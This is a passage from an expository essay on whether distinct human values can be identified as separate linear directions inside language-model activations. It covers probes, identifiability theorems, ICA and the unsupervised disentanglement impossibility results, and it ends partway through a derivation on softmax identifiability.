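# Whether distinct values can be identified as separate representations inside neural networks

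## Values, activations and what "separate" means

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next word of a text. Some researchers look for where these networks encode human concepts, including values such as fairness, loyalty, security and care for others. To find fairness, for example, they usually give the network texts that express fairness and texts that do not, compare the numbers it computes for each, and use the comparison to extract a direction labelled "fairness". They can then use that direction to measure how much fairness a new text involves, or add it to the network's computation to push its answers towards fair outcomes.

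Both uses assume that the direction represents fairness and not a blend, such as fairness plus care, or a general signal that the text concerns morality. A blend can pass many tests, since it will score fair texts above neutral ones, and adding it to the model's activations may well make answers fairer. Ruling it out requires evidence that, together with stated assumptions, leaves only one possible answer. Statisticians call this identifiability.

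### Activations and directions

A network splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers. It then processes these vectors in stages called layers. Each layer computes new vectors from the previous layer's vectors, and the last layer produces probabilities for the next token. The vector at a given layer for a given input is the activation, and each number in it belongs to one neuron. OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation. Since a text has many tokens, an experimenter must either pick one token's activation or average the activations of all the tokens, as Reblitz-Richardson (2026) does in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*.

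An activation of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions, and a direction in that space is an arrow from the origin. Adding the arrow to an activation moves the activation in that direction. Multiplying the two entry by entry and summing the results gives a single score, called the dot product.

Experimenters mostly find a value vector in one of two ways. The simpler is the difference of means, which takes the average activation of texts that express the value and subtracts the average activation of texts that do not. *Value Entanglement* (2026) does this for moral, grammatical and economic value, using contrasts such as a Fabergé egg and a plastic Easter egg. The other way is to train a linear probe, a small classifier that takes the dot product of the activation with a list of weights w, adds a constant b, and converts the sum into a probability that the text expresses the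 value. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities match the labels.

Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Value Alignment in Large Language Models through Controlled Value Vector Activation*, train a probe for each of ten values and also call its weights, scaled to length one, a "value vector". The name therefore covers two different things. A difference of means records how the activation moves when the value appears. Probe weights are an attempt at a readout, a rule for weighting the neurons so that the sum estimates how strongly the value is present. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, make the difference exact. If every activation h is rewritten in new coordinates as Ah, where A is an invertible matrix, then a difference of means v becomes Av, while the probe weights w must become the transposed inverse of A times w to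 keep the scores the same. Both are lists of 2,048 numbers, but they change differently with the coordinates, and converting one into the other requires an extra assumption about lengths and angles.

### The hypothesis that concepts are directions

A network is not guaranteed to encode a concept as a direction. The claim that it does is called the linear representation hypothesis. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three versions of it in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. In the subspace version, the difference between "king" and "queen" points the same way as the difference between "man" and "woman". In the measurement version, a linear probe can estimate the concept. In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept in the output without changing others. Park and colleagues prove that the three can be unified under certain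 conditions, but their proof covers only the last layer, just before the network picks a word, while most experiments on values use the middle layers.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum in which each concept contributes its own vector, multiplied by the degree to which the text expresses that concept. Linear accessibility means that a linear readout can recover that degree from the activation. A network could therefore represent a value linearly without making it linearly accessible, because the contributions of other concepts may obscure it.

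In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) report that the strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, is false. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that some features are directions, is very hard to refute because any failure can be attributed to the choice of feature. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim tied to one model, layer, feature and set of texts.

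Researchers trained linear probes on a network that had learned the board game Othello. Their first probes, for "black stone" against "white stone", were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99%. The network had encoded the board linearly, but by whose stone it was rather than by colour. Something similar could happen with morality. A network may represent moral matters linearly but divide them into categories no psychologist would use.

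### Two maps of human values

Experiments on values in language models mostly borrow their list of values from one of two psychological theories.

Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values treats values as broad goals that hold across situations and matter more to some people than to others. The 1992 version lists ten: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Schwartz arranges them in a circle. An action that expresses one value tends to express its neighbours too, while pursuing a value tends to block those on the opposite side. Schwartz (2022) gives power against universalism and tradition against hedonism as examples of such conflicts. Two broad oppositions organise the circle: openness to change against conservation, and self-enhancement against self-transcendence.

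The circle describes motives, but a single text may still express opposed values. In *Beyond Independent Labels*, Yeste and Rosso (2026) build software to detect values in sentences. They penalise opposed pairs without forbidding them, because real arguments contain conflict and compromise. Of the 7,402 test sentences that express any value, only 901 express more than one.

The circle is also a continuum, so it can be divided in any number of ways, as *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test* points out. In 2012, Schwartz and colleagues divided the same circle into 19 narrower values. The theory therefore gives no single correct list of values, even for people, and anyone who asks whether a network separates the Schwartz values has already chosen how finely to divide the circle.

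Moral Foundations Theory starts from moral judgment. In *Moral Judgment*, the psychologist Jonathan Haidt describes a small set of innate psychological systems on which each culture builds its own virtues. The common list pairs six virtues with their violations: care and harm, fairness and cheating, liberty and oppression, loyalty and betrayal, authority and subversion, and sanctity and degradation. In the theory, care, fairness and liberty are "individualizing" because they protect individuals, while loyalty, authority and sanctity are "binding" because they hold groups together.

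Haidt observes that American progressives tend to understand fairness as equality, while conservatives tend to understand it as proportionality, or getting what one has earned. A later revision of moral foundations theory splits fairness into these two values. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) uses that revision and groups equality with the individualizing foundations and proportionality with the binding ones. A "fairness" direction built on the older list could therefore mix two values from opposite sides of the theory's main divide, even if the experimenter made no mistake.

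The two theories also classify the same statements differently, and their categories don't map one-to-one. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) lists value statements with labels from both theories. Statements under one of Schwartz's universalism values are variously labelled with the foundations fairness and care, fairness and loyalty, or fairness and liberty. A statement under achievement is also labelled fairness and loyalty.

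Both theories describe people and are based on how people answer questions and behave. A network learns from text, and Abootorabi and colleagues state that nothing guarantees its directions will follow the human scheme. A probe won't reveal a mismatch, because a probe trained on labels for loyalty returns a direction regardless of how the network itself distinguishes values. In *Position*, a paper on the evidence that claims about network internals require, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of error, in which human concepts are projected onto "alien" structure.

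### Knowing a value and acting on it

Suppose a model can define loyalty, find the betrayal in a novel and predict that readers will condemn it. But when a user asks whether to testify against a brother, the model gives the same advice it would give if the brother were a stranger, and the same is true in every similar case. This model has a value concept of loyalty, meaning that it encodes what loyalty is and where it applies. But loyalty is not one of its operative values, which are the values that shape what it chooses or recommends.

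Lee and colleagues draw a more general distinction between forming a representation and using it. A probe can show that a feature is present in the activations, but only an intervention can show that later layers rely on it. This distinction differs from the one between a concept and an operative value. The model in the example uses its encoding of loyalty whenever someone asks it whether a character was disloyal, but it never gives loyalty any weight in a recommendation. An intervention that changes the model's answers to questions about loyalty would therefore establish use and still leave open whether the model gives loyalty any weight. Without further evidence, a direction called "loyalty" is evidence only about the concept.

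### Care and fairness in two neurons

Take a network with only two neurons and two values. Let c be the degree to which a text expresses care, and f the degree to which it expresses fairness. These are latent factors, variables that nobody observes directly but that help to produce the data. When care rises by one unit, the activation moves by (1, 0). When fairness rises by one unit, it moves by (1, 1). The activation for any text is therefore

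h = c·(1, 0) + f·(1, 1) = (c + f, f).

The two value vectors overlap. Their cosine, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles, is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Care and fairness can still be read out separately and exactly. The readout (1, −1) gives (c + f) − f = c, which is care, and the readout (0, 1) gives f, which is fairness. This works because each readout is at right angles to the other value's vector. The value vectors don't need to be at right angles to each other. Garg and colleagues illustrate the same situation with the concepts "cat" and "happy".

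Now suppose the researcher uses the fairness vector (1, 1) as a probe. The score is (c + f) + f = c + 2f. A text with two units of care and no fairness scores 2, and so does a text with one unit of fairness and no care. The probe therefore mixes the two values even though the network represents them separately.

The care readout puts a weight of −1 on the second neuron, which care does not affect, to cancel the effect of fairness. Neuroscientists see the same thing when they decode brain recordings. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* notes that decoders put weight on sources with no relevant signal just to cancel correlated noise. Its remedy is to multiply the weights by the covariance of the recordings, which turns a readout back into the pattern that carries the signal. This also works here. If c and f vary independently with variance 1, the covariance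 matrix of the activations has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (1, 0), the care vector.

The discussion so far assumed that the value vectors are known. In practice, a researcher estimates them from examples, which differ in more than the intended value. Suppose the "fair" texts contain one unit more fairness than the neutral ones and, by accident, half a unit more care. The difference of means is then (1, 1) + ½·(1, 0) = (1.5, 1). If the researcher trusts this vector and looks for a care readout at right angles to it, the result is (1, −1.5), which returns c − ½f instead of c, so the flaw in the fairness examples also distorts the measurement of care.

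Jin and colleagues had this problem with the value of security. They asked GPT-4o for texts that did and did not express it, and the texts that did were full of words like "digital" and "financial". Of the 25 most frequent words in those texts, 22 were not among the 25 most frequent in the other texts. When they had GPT-4o rewrite each text to express the opposite value in the same setting, that number fell to 8.

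### Four grades of separateness

"Separate" can mean at least four things in this setting, and papers on value directions do not always say which they have in mind.

1. Decodable: for each value there is a readout whose score tracks the degree to which a text expresses it, within a stated error and over a stated set of texts.
2. Linearly independent: no value vector is a weighted sum of the others.
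3. Orthogonal: any two value vectors stand at right angles.
4. Separately changeable: some intervention raises or lowers one value in the network and leaves the others where they were.

Decoding two values from a network's activations does not by itself show that the network represents them separately. If care and fairness always rise and fall together in the test texts, a single readout decodes both, even if the network has only one general moral signal.

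Linear independence rules that network out. It also guarantees that a set of exact readouts exists when the activation is a sum of value vectors, as in the example, however small the angles between the vectors. Smaller angles make these readouts more sensitive to noise. For two value vectors of length one with cosine ρ, each exact readout has length 1/√(1 − ρ²). This is 1.4 at a cosine of 0.71 and about 7 at 0.99, where random noise in the neurons comes through about seven times as strongly as it would if the vectors were orthogonal. Values that overlap heavily are therefore still separable, but harder to measure. Yao and colleagues show that independence also survives any change of coordinates, so it is a property of the representation rather than of the coordinates used to describe it.

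Linear independence is hard to reconcile with Schwartz's circle of values. Abootorabi and colleagues space 20 values evenly around the circle, 18 degrees apart, and use the cosines of the angles between them as the theory's prediction. Twenty directions in a plane cannot be linearly independent, because any two that are not on the same line determine all the rest. A network whose value directions matched this arrangement exactly would fit the human theory, but no one could recover 20 separate value strengths from its activations.

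A space of d dimensions holds at most d independent vectors, and a language model surely has to represent more concepts than it has neurons in a layer. Garg and colleagues show that if a text involves at most k of m concepts at a time, a number of neurons proportional to k² log m is enough for linear readouts to recover every concept approximately. When k is small, the concepts can far outnumber the neurons, because the number of neurons required grows only with the logarithm of m. The concepts' vectors then cannot all be independent, but each concept can still be decoded to within a small error.

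Papers often report orthogonality because a cosine is easy to compute, but whether two vectors are orthogonal depends on the coordinates. Suppose we replace each activation (h₁, h₂) in the example with (h₁ − h₂, h₂). The care vector stays (1, 0), the fairness vector becomes (0, 1), and the cosine drops from 0.71 to zero, although the activations carry the same information as before. Yao and colleagues conclude that a claim about cosines has to specify an inner product, the rule that defines lengths and angles. Lee and colleagues note that even random vectors are nearly orthogonal in spaces of thousands of dimensions, so near-orthogonality can arise by chance. *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raises this objection against Park and colleagues.

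Linear readouts also don't need the value vectors to be orthogonal. Garg and colleagues construct a case in which all the vectors point in nearly the same direction and linear readouts still recover every concept to within a small error. This construction requires long vectors. If the value vectors and readouts all have a length close to one, and the readouts are nearly exact, then the vectors must be nearly orthogonal.

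To change one value without changing another, a researcher has to add the right vector to the activation. In the example, adding (1, 0) raises care by 1 and leaves fairness alone, while adding (1, 1) raises fairness by 1 and leaves care alone. Adding the weights of an excellent probe for care, (1, −1), raises care by 2 but also lowers fairness by 1, so a probe that measures a value well can be a poor choice for changing it. This arithmetic covers only one layer. Later layers may combine the two values again, so researchers have to test whether a change stays confined to one value in the model's output.

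Sometimes no experiment could separate two concepts, because the concepts themselves do not vary freely. Park and colleagues call two concepts causally separable when every combination of their settings makes sense. Switching a word from English to French and switching it from male to female are separable, because "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" all exist. Switching from English to French and from English to Russian are not, because a word cannot be switched to both languages at once. Some pairs of values may also not be separable. When two people have contributed unequally, for example, no division of the proceeds is both equal and proportional to their contributions, so a network that could not increase both values at once would be representing them correctly.

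None of the four grades requires each value to have its own neurons. In a layer with two neurons, the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, but each involves both neurons. Shared neurons are easy to find in real models. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (2025) lists one neuron in layer 11 under both conformity and power; it responds to language about safety, approval, consent and caution. This overlap is little evidence about whether conformity and power are separate directions, because a neuron is only one axis of the activation space and a value vector can point in any direction.

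### When is the division unique?

All four grades are limited because they describe how the network arranges a given list of values without testing the list itself.

Every text in the two-neuron network can also be described by g and f instead of c and f, where g = c + f is "concern for others". The activation (c + f, f) is then g·(1, 0) + f·(0, 1). Both factors are decodable, and each has its own neuron. Their vectors are independent and orthogonal, and adding either vector changes only its own factor. The division into concern and fairness therefore does at least as well as the division into care and fairness by every standard so far, and better on orthogonality. But if care and fairness are the factors that actually produced the texts, the division into concern and fairness is wrong, because "concern" is a blend of the two.

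Some differences between descriptions of values are harmless, such as listing fairness before care, or measuring care on a scale twice as long or with the sign reversed. Replacing care with care plus fairness changes what is being described. In Joshi and colleagues' terms, an equivalence class is a set of hypotheses that the available evidence cannot distinguish. A quantity is identifiable up to such a class if it is the same throughout the class and different in every other class. For the division into values to be usefully identifiable, the class must contain only descriptions that differ in harmless ways.

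Suppose that latent factors z₁, …, zₖ, one for each value, produce the activations a researcher observes. Let ẑ₁, …, ẑₖ be any other set of factors that fits the same evidence and satisfies the same assumptions. The question is which evidence and assumptions guarantee that each ẑᵢ is a rescaled copy of a single zⱼ, with a different zⱼ for each ẑᵢ.

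## Why the distribution of activations does not single out the value axes

If a researcher runs a million texts through a network and records one activation for each, without any labels, the result is a cloud of points. The researcher can see only where the points are dense and which coordinates rise together. Statisticians call this the distribution of the activations, and they call a method unsupervised if it uses only the distribution. Unsupervised methods are attractive for studying values because they don't start from a human list such as Schwartz's ten. If the cloud had natural axes, and these were the factors that produced the texts, a researcher could see how the network divides values and compare that with the psychologists' division.

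Without further assumptions, this is impossible, and two values are enough to prove it.

### Rotating two Gaussian values

Take the two-neuron network again, with activation h = c·(1, 0) + f·(1, 1). Suppose that care and fairness are independent, so that knowing how much care a text expresses gives no information about its fairness. Suppose also that each follows the standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, so that negative numbers mean "less than average". The probability density of the pair is

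p(c, f) = (1/2π) · exp(−(c² + f²)/2).

The density depends only on c² + f², the squared distance from the origin, so the cloud of (c, f) pairs is perfectly round. Now turn the axes by 45 degrees:

u = (c + f)/√2 and v = (f − c)/√2.

Since u² + v² = c² + f², the pair (u, v) has exactly the same density as (c, f). The new factors are therefore also independent standard Gaussians. But u is a blend of care and fairness in equal parts, and v is the amount by which fairness exceeds care. In terms of these factors the same activation is

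h = u·(√2, 1/√2) + v·(0, 1/√2).

The hypothesis that texts vary in u and v, with these two vectors, predicts exactly the same distribution of activations as the hypothesis that they vary in care and fairness, so more data can't distinguish the two. Rotating by any angle other than 45 degrees gives another pair of independent factors that fits the data equally well.

Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti (2023), in *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models*, explain why Gaussian data do not single out the underlying factors by comparing the number of equations with the number of unknowns. Means and covariances completely determine a Gaussian distribution. With two neurons, the two variances and one covariance give three equations, but the two value vectors contain four unknown numbers. With 2,048 neurons and 2,048 value vectors, there are about 2.1 million equations for 4.2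 million unknowns.

Principal component analysis, a common way to choose axes for a cloud of activations, follows a convention. It takes the direction of greatest variance first, then the direction of greatest remaining variance at right angles to it, and so on. In the two-neuron network, the first direction is (0.85, 0.53), and the score along it is 0.85c + 1.38f, which mixes care and fairness.

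### When the mixing is linear

Gaussian distributions are the worst case. If care and fairness are instead uniform, so that every degree between −1 and 1 is equally common, the (c, f) pairs fill a square. After a 45-degree turn, the square stands on one corner, and v must be zero when u is at its maximum. This makes u and v dependent, so a researcher who requires independent factors can reject them.

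Independent component analysis (ICA) assumes that the activation is x = As, where A is an invertible matrix and the factors in s are independent. If at most one factor is Gaussian, any linear transformation of x that produces independent factors recovers the true ones, up to harmless differences in order, scale and sign.

For two factors the proof is short. The researcher first rescales the activations so that they are uncorrelated and have variance 1, which leaves only a rotation by some unknown angle θ. Let q₁ and q₂ be the logarithms of the two factors' densities, and suppose that the rotated factors are independent as well. The logarithm of their joint density is then a sum of one function for each rotated factor, so its mixed second derivative must be zero. Written in terms of the original factors, this condition is

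sin θ · cos θ · (q₁″(s₁) − q₂″(s₂)) = 0 for all s₁ and s₂.

The condition holds if θ is a multiple of 90 degrees, which only swaps the factors or reverses their signs. Otherwise q₁″(s₁) must equal q₂″(s₂) for all values of s₁ and s₂, so both must be constant. Only a Gaussian has a log density with a constant second derivative, so both factors would have to be Gaussian. This proof requires twice-differentiable densities, but Darmois and Skitovich proved a more general version in the 1950s.

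ICA programs search for the directions along which the activations are least Gaussian, because sums of independent quantities tend to be closer to Gaussian than the quantities themselves. When each distribution is scaled to mean 0 and variance 1, the average fourth power is 1.8 for a uniform factor, 2.4 for an equal blend of two independent uniform factors, and 3 for a Gaussian.

Linear independent component analysis (ICA) would identify the value axes if every factor contributed to the activation along a fixed direction and all the factors were independent. The basic theorem also assumes that there is no noise and that there are as many factors as neurons. But a language model probably has more concepts than neurons, and some of its features are not directions.

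### When the mixing can be curved

If the map from factors to activations can be any smooth, invertible function, independence is no longer enough. Darmois showed this in 1952, and Hyvärinen and Pajunen generalised the result in 1999. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja (2001), in *Independent Component Analysis*, set out the construction. With two neurons it has two steps:

1. Replace the first neuron's number, h₁, with its percentile y₁ among all texts.
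2. Replace the second neuron's number, h₂, with its percentile y₂ among texts that have the same h₁.

Whatever y₁ is, y₂ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the two are independent. With more neurons, each new activation is replaced by its percentile among texts with the same activations on all the earlier neurons. Every distribution of activations with a density therefore has a set of independent factors. It has infinitely many such sets, because a researcher can apply any invertible linear map to the activations before repeating the procedure.

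In the two-neuron network with Gaussian values, the procedure's result depends on which neuron the researcher starts with. Starting with the first neuron, whose number is c + f, returns the percentiles of u and v. Starting with the second, whose number is f, returns the percentiles of fairness and care. Both runs produce two perfectly independent factors. Only one pair is right, but the researcher can't tell which from the activations. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (Gresele, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) makes the general point that the order of the observed variables is arbitrary and each order can give a different solution.

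If independence is the only criterion, any observed variable can count as one of the hidden factors, a consequence that *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables* (2018) calls absurd. Every neuron would then qualify. The paper extends this to transformations of the observed variables, so a researcher could start from a direction that tracks sentence length and complete it to a full set of independent "factors". Assuming that the factors are non-Gaussian no longer helps, because a factor's percentiles can be mapped to any distribution.

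The factors can still be recovered after some kinds of nonlinear mixing. Hyvärinen, Karhunen and Oja report that if the factors mix linearly and each neuron then applies its own invertible nonlinear function to the sum, the factors are recoverable up to order, scale and sign, under weak conditions.

### Theorem 1 of Locatello and colleagues

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a version of the result that machine learning researchers now cite most often. Let z = (z₁, …, z_d) be d factors, with d > 1, whose density is the product p(z₁)·…·p(z_d). Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions F, from the range of z onto itself, with two properties:

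- F(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Almost everywhere, every partial derivative ∂Fᵢ/∂zⱼ differs from zero.

The theorem needs only a few modest premises. It requires at least two factors, since a single factor has nothing to blend with. The factors must have a density, so they vary by degree and are not simply present or absent. The product form means they are independent. The theorem does not depend on how the factors produce the data, so it applies to any network and any layer.

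F is one-to-one, so the new factors carry all the information in the true ones. None of its derivatives is zero, so a small change in any one true factor changes every new factor. Locatello and colleagues call this complete entanglement. The new factors also have the same distribution as the true ones, so knowing in advance exactly how care and fairness are distributed wouldn't help tell the two sets apart.

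The proof gets round the corners of the square. Let care and fairness be uniform between 0 and 1. A plain rotation is detectable, so the construction takes a detour:

1. Map each value to the Gaussian scale, so that a value at the 90th percentile becomes 1.28 and one at the 50th becomes 0.
2. Rotate by 45 degrees, which a Gaussian cloud does not reveal.
3. Map each result back to a percentile.

A text with care 0.9 and fairness 0.5 becomes (1.28, 0), then (0.91, −0.91), and finally (0.82, 0.18). A text with care 0.5 and the same fairness stays at (0.5, 0.5). Although the two texts differ only in care, they differ in both new factors. Over all texts, the new factors still fill the square evenly. If the values have some other distribution, the researcher first converts them to percentiles, then converts back at the end.

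The same procedure works for any number of values. For ten independent values, one of the rotations in the proof replaces each Gaussian score with a blend of all ten, made of 0.8 times the original score minus 0.2 times each of the other nine. The squares of these weights add up to 1, so the variance stays the same.

Suppose the true factors z produce the activations h = G(z). The blended factors ẑ = F(z) produce the same activations through G(F⁻¹(ẑ)). A method that receives only activations will give the same answer whether the true factors are z or ẑ, so it must be wrong in at least one of the two cases. Linear ICA avoids this problem when the values are uniform and G is linear, because G(F⁻¹(ẑ)) is then a nonlinear function of ẑ and linear ICA considers only linear functions.

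*A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), by the same researchers, stresses that the result holds even with infinite data. It concludes that unsupervised learning is still possible but needs two kinds of inductive bias. The method must favour one solution over the others, and the data must have the structure that makes the favoured solution the true one.

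### Twelve thousand models of images

In 2019, many researchers believed that existing methods already had suitable biases. Most of these methods were variational autoencoders (VAEs), networks that compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it from them. Locatello and colleagues tested six versions, each with an extra penalty or constraint meant to make each number track a single factor. They used seven sets of simple images with known factors, such as an object's shape, size and position. They trained each version on each image set at six penalty strengths, with 50 random starting points, or seeds, per combination, for a total of 12,600 models.

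The choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Researchers couldn't reliably recognise the good runs without labels, because quantities such as how well a model rebuilt its images didn't reliably predict the disentanglement score. Choosing settings on one set of images and using them on another didn't help much either. Settings chosen this way did at least as well as random ones in 59.3% of trials, and in 54.9% when the researchers also switched to a different score. An extended study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020), reached the same conclusions with more than 14,000 models and eight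 sets of images.

These were small networks trained on toy images, so the percentages are weak evidence about language models. The problem of choosing between runs is more general. If someone trained several unsupervised models on the same activations and got different "values" from each, choosing between them would be even harder, because values have no known true factors to score against.

### What follows for activations

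The theorem limits every method that uses only the distribution of activations, including clustering, principal component analysis and autoencoders. Inspecting the directions afterwards does not reliably solve this. If a method returned u from the two-neuron network, the highest-scoring texts would be high in both care and fairness, and a researcher might reasonably name the direction "moral concern", even though it blends the two factors that produced the texts.

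The theorem limits what an observer can learn from the distribution of activations alone. It does not show that networks mix their values. In the two-neuron network, care and fairness can both be read out exactly, but so can u and v, and the distribution gives no reason to prefer one pair to the other.

The theorem also does not apply to methods that use labels, such as a difference of means or a linear probe. Suppose human readers rate each text for care. On average, texts with higher ratings will be further along (1, 0), and the ratings will track c rather than u. The two descriptions no longer fit the evidence equally well, because the evidence includes how activations and ratings vary together. Both methods still depend on the quality of their examples.

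The theorem's assumption that the degree of each value has a density may also fail for text. Many texts express no fairness at all, so the degree of fairness may be exactly zero much of the time, and then it has no density. Methods based on sparsity try to exploit this. But if the degree of fairness is often very close to zero rather than exactly zero, its distribution still has a density and the theorem applies again.

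The results also do not use the order of the activations, although sentences come in sequence. Hyvärinen and colleagues review proofs that the factors can be identified from ordered data even when the mixing is nonlinear. The factors must be independent of one another, and each must depend on its own past strongly enough and in a sufficiently non-Gaussian way. Requiring independence across time as well as at each moment rules out many blends of the factors.

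### Values that rise and fall together

Independence is the premise that values most obviously violate. Neighbouring values on Schwartz's circle tend to be positively correlated, and the situation can also affect several values at once. For *Value Faces* (Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), 18 people contributed 79 chat logs, and a language model rated each conversation for the ten Schwartz values. The ratings alone identified which relationship a conversation came from at twice the odds of guessing. One example profile shows more self-direction, achievement and power with an advisor than in the person's other relationships. *Value Faces* does not report correlations between values, but in a pool of such conversations, these three values would rise together whenever the person was talking to the advisor.

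Theorem 1 covers only independent factors, but the general problem also applies to correlated values. Gresele and colleagues point out that the percentile construction returns independent factors even when the true ones are dependent. They conclude that for unordered data, no fixed assumption about the factors' distribution is enough by itself to identify them.

Correlation can even lead a method to the wrong axes. Suppose care and fairness are jointly Gaussian, each with variance 1, and have a correlation of 0.6. Their sum and difference are then independent, because the covariance of "care plus fairness" and "fairness minus care" is the variance of fairness minus the variance of care, which is zero. A method that looks for independent factors will therefore find this sum and difference rather than care and fairness, which are correlated. The sum has a variance of 3.2 and the difference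 only 0.8, so the sum would look like the network's main moral dimension. A researcher could mistake this for a discovery about the network, when it reflects the correlation in the texts and the method's assumption that factors are independent.

*On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) proves more generally that if a model assumes independent factors but the true factors are dependent, it can match the data perfectly only by entangling them. In the paper's example, a model might merge foot length and body height into a single factor for size.

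They also trained 4,260 models on images in which they had correlated two factors. In one set of images, large objects tended to appear at particular viewing angles. When the correlation was strong, the models typically used one number for the shared trend and another for departures from it, like the sum and the difference above. An entanglement score for size and angle rose from 0.08 without correlation to 0.13, 0.26 and 0.38 as the correlation strengthened, while the median for the other pairs of factors stayed near 0.09. On two other sets the effect was much smaller, with scores of 0.17 and 0.20 at the strongest correlation, against medians of 0.13 and 0.16. Standard disentanglement scores, which average over all factors, did not reveal the problem.

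The entangled models retained the information. In the model examined closely, the two numbers still encoded combinations of size and angle absent from training, in positions that extended the existing pattern. A linear correction fitted to 100 labelled images cut the score from 0.38 to 0.17, and using 10,000 labels lowered it only to 0.15. If values behave similarly, a modest number of good labels could identify the value axes, which no quantity of unlabelled activations can do.

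### Right angles and free combinations

Since 2019, researchers have mostly responded to the impossibility results by using additional information. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) describes auxiliary information, such as labels or known conditions, as a central way to restore identifiability. *Towards Unsupervised Causal Representation Learning via Latent Additive Noise Model Causal Autoencoders* (December 2025) still described recovery without supervision as an open challenge.

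Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, have since proved that two assumptions about the factors can replace both labels and independence. The first, which builds on work by Gresele and colleagues, is that at every point a small increase in one factor moves the data at right angles to the movement that any other factor causes. A further technical condition excludes effects that appear only when several factors change together. The second assumption is that every combination of factor values can occur, even if some are rare. Together, the assumptions fix the factors up to their order and a separate rescaling of each.

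They illustrate the second assumption with a ball on a playing field. Its position can be described by length and width, or by distance and angle from some point, and both pairs satisfy the right-angle condition. But on a rectangular field, only length and width can occur in any combination, because the greatest distances are possible only at angles towards the corners.

Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models fitted the data equally well with or without the right-angle constraint, but those without it consistently failed to recover the factors. The constrained models often recovered them almost perfectly, and did about as well when the factors were dependent as when they were independent. The data were designed to satisfy both of the theorem's assumptions, so the experiment confirms the theorem but doesn't show how often real data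 satisfy those assumptions.

The result also helps explain why VAEs sometimes worked in the earlier image experiments. The standard VAE treats the uncertainty in each of its numbers separately, which indirectly favours right angles. When Simon and colleagues replaced that treatment with a more flexible one, a common disentanglement score fell from 0.53 to 0.18 on one set of images and from 0.19 to 0.10 on another.

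This does not contradict Locatello and colleagues, who ruled out recovery without inductive biases. Simon and colleagues assume such a bias, and their guarantee holds only if the data satisfy it. Both assumptions are doubtful for values. In the two-neuron network, the care and fairness vectors have a cosine of 0.71, so the right-angle condition fails even though both values can be read perfectly. Angles also depend on the coordinates, so anyone applying the method to activations would first have to justify a particular way of measuring angles.

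Care and fairness can plausibly vary independently, since a text can express a lot of either without the other. Equality and proportionality cannot when people have contributed unequally, because equal shares are then not proportional to contributions. Values would also not vary independently in a network where they lay on Schwartz's flat circle, since two neighbouring values would determine all the rest.

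## What next-token prediction fixes about internal representations

The impossibility results apply to an observer who sees only activations. With a language model, the observer can also use the probability the model assigns to every possible next token after each text. The model computes all of these probabilities from the last layer's activation by one simple formula, so two networks that agree on every probability must have closely related last-layer activations.

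### The last step of a language model

Call the text so far x and a candidate for the next token y. The network turns the text into a last-layer activation h(x), and it stores a vector g(y) for every token in its vocabulary. The probability of y after x is

p(y | x) = exp(h(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(h(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all tokens y′. This formula is the softmax. The dot product h(x)·g(y) is the token's score, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

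Suppose the two-neuron network, with activation (c + f, f), has a vocabulary of three tokens: "the" with vector (0, 0), "kind" with (1, −1) and "fair" with (0, 1). Their scores are 0, c and f. A text with two units of care and one of fairness gives the activation (3, 1) and scores of 0, 2 and 1, so the probabilities are 9% for "the", 67% for "kind" and 24% for "fair".

Now replace every activation h(x) with Ah(x), where A is any invertible matrix, and every token vector g(y) with (Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y). The score becomes

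(Ah(x))·((Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y)) = h(x)ᵀAᵀ(Aᵀ)⁻¹g(y) = h(x)·g(y).

Every score and probability stays the same. In the three-token network, the matrix that subtracts the second neuron from the first changes the activation to (c, f) and the vectors for "kind" and "fair" to (1, 0) and (0, 1). The scores are still 0, c and f, so no test of the network's predictions could distinguish the two versions.

### Only linear blends remain

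Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that under one condition the predictions leave no other freedom. Take two networks with the same predictions and compare the probabilities of two tokens, such as "kind" and "the". In the ratio of the two probabilities the softmax denominators cancel, and the logarithm of the ratio is (g(kind) − g(the))·h(x). Since both networks have the same ratio,

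(g₁(kind) − g₁(the))·h₁(x) = (g₂(kind) − g₂(the))·h₂(x) for every text x.

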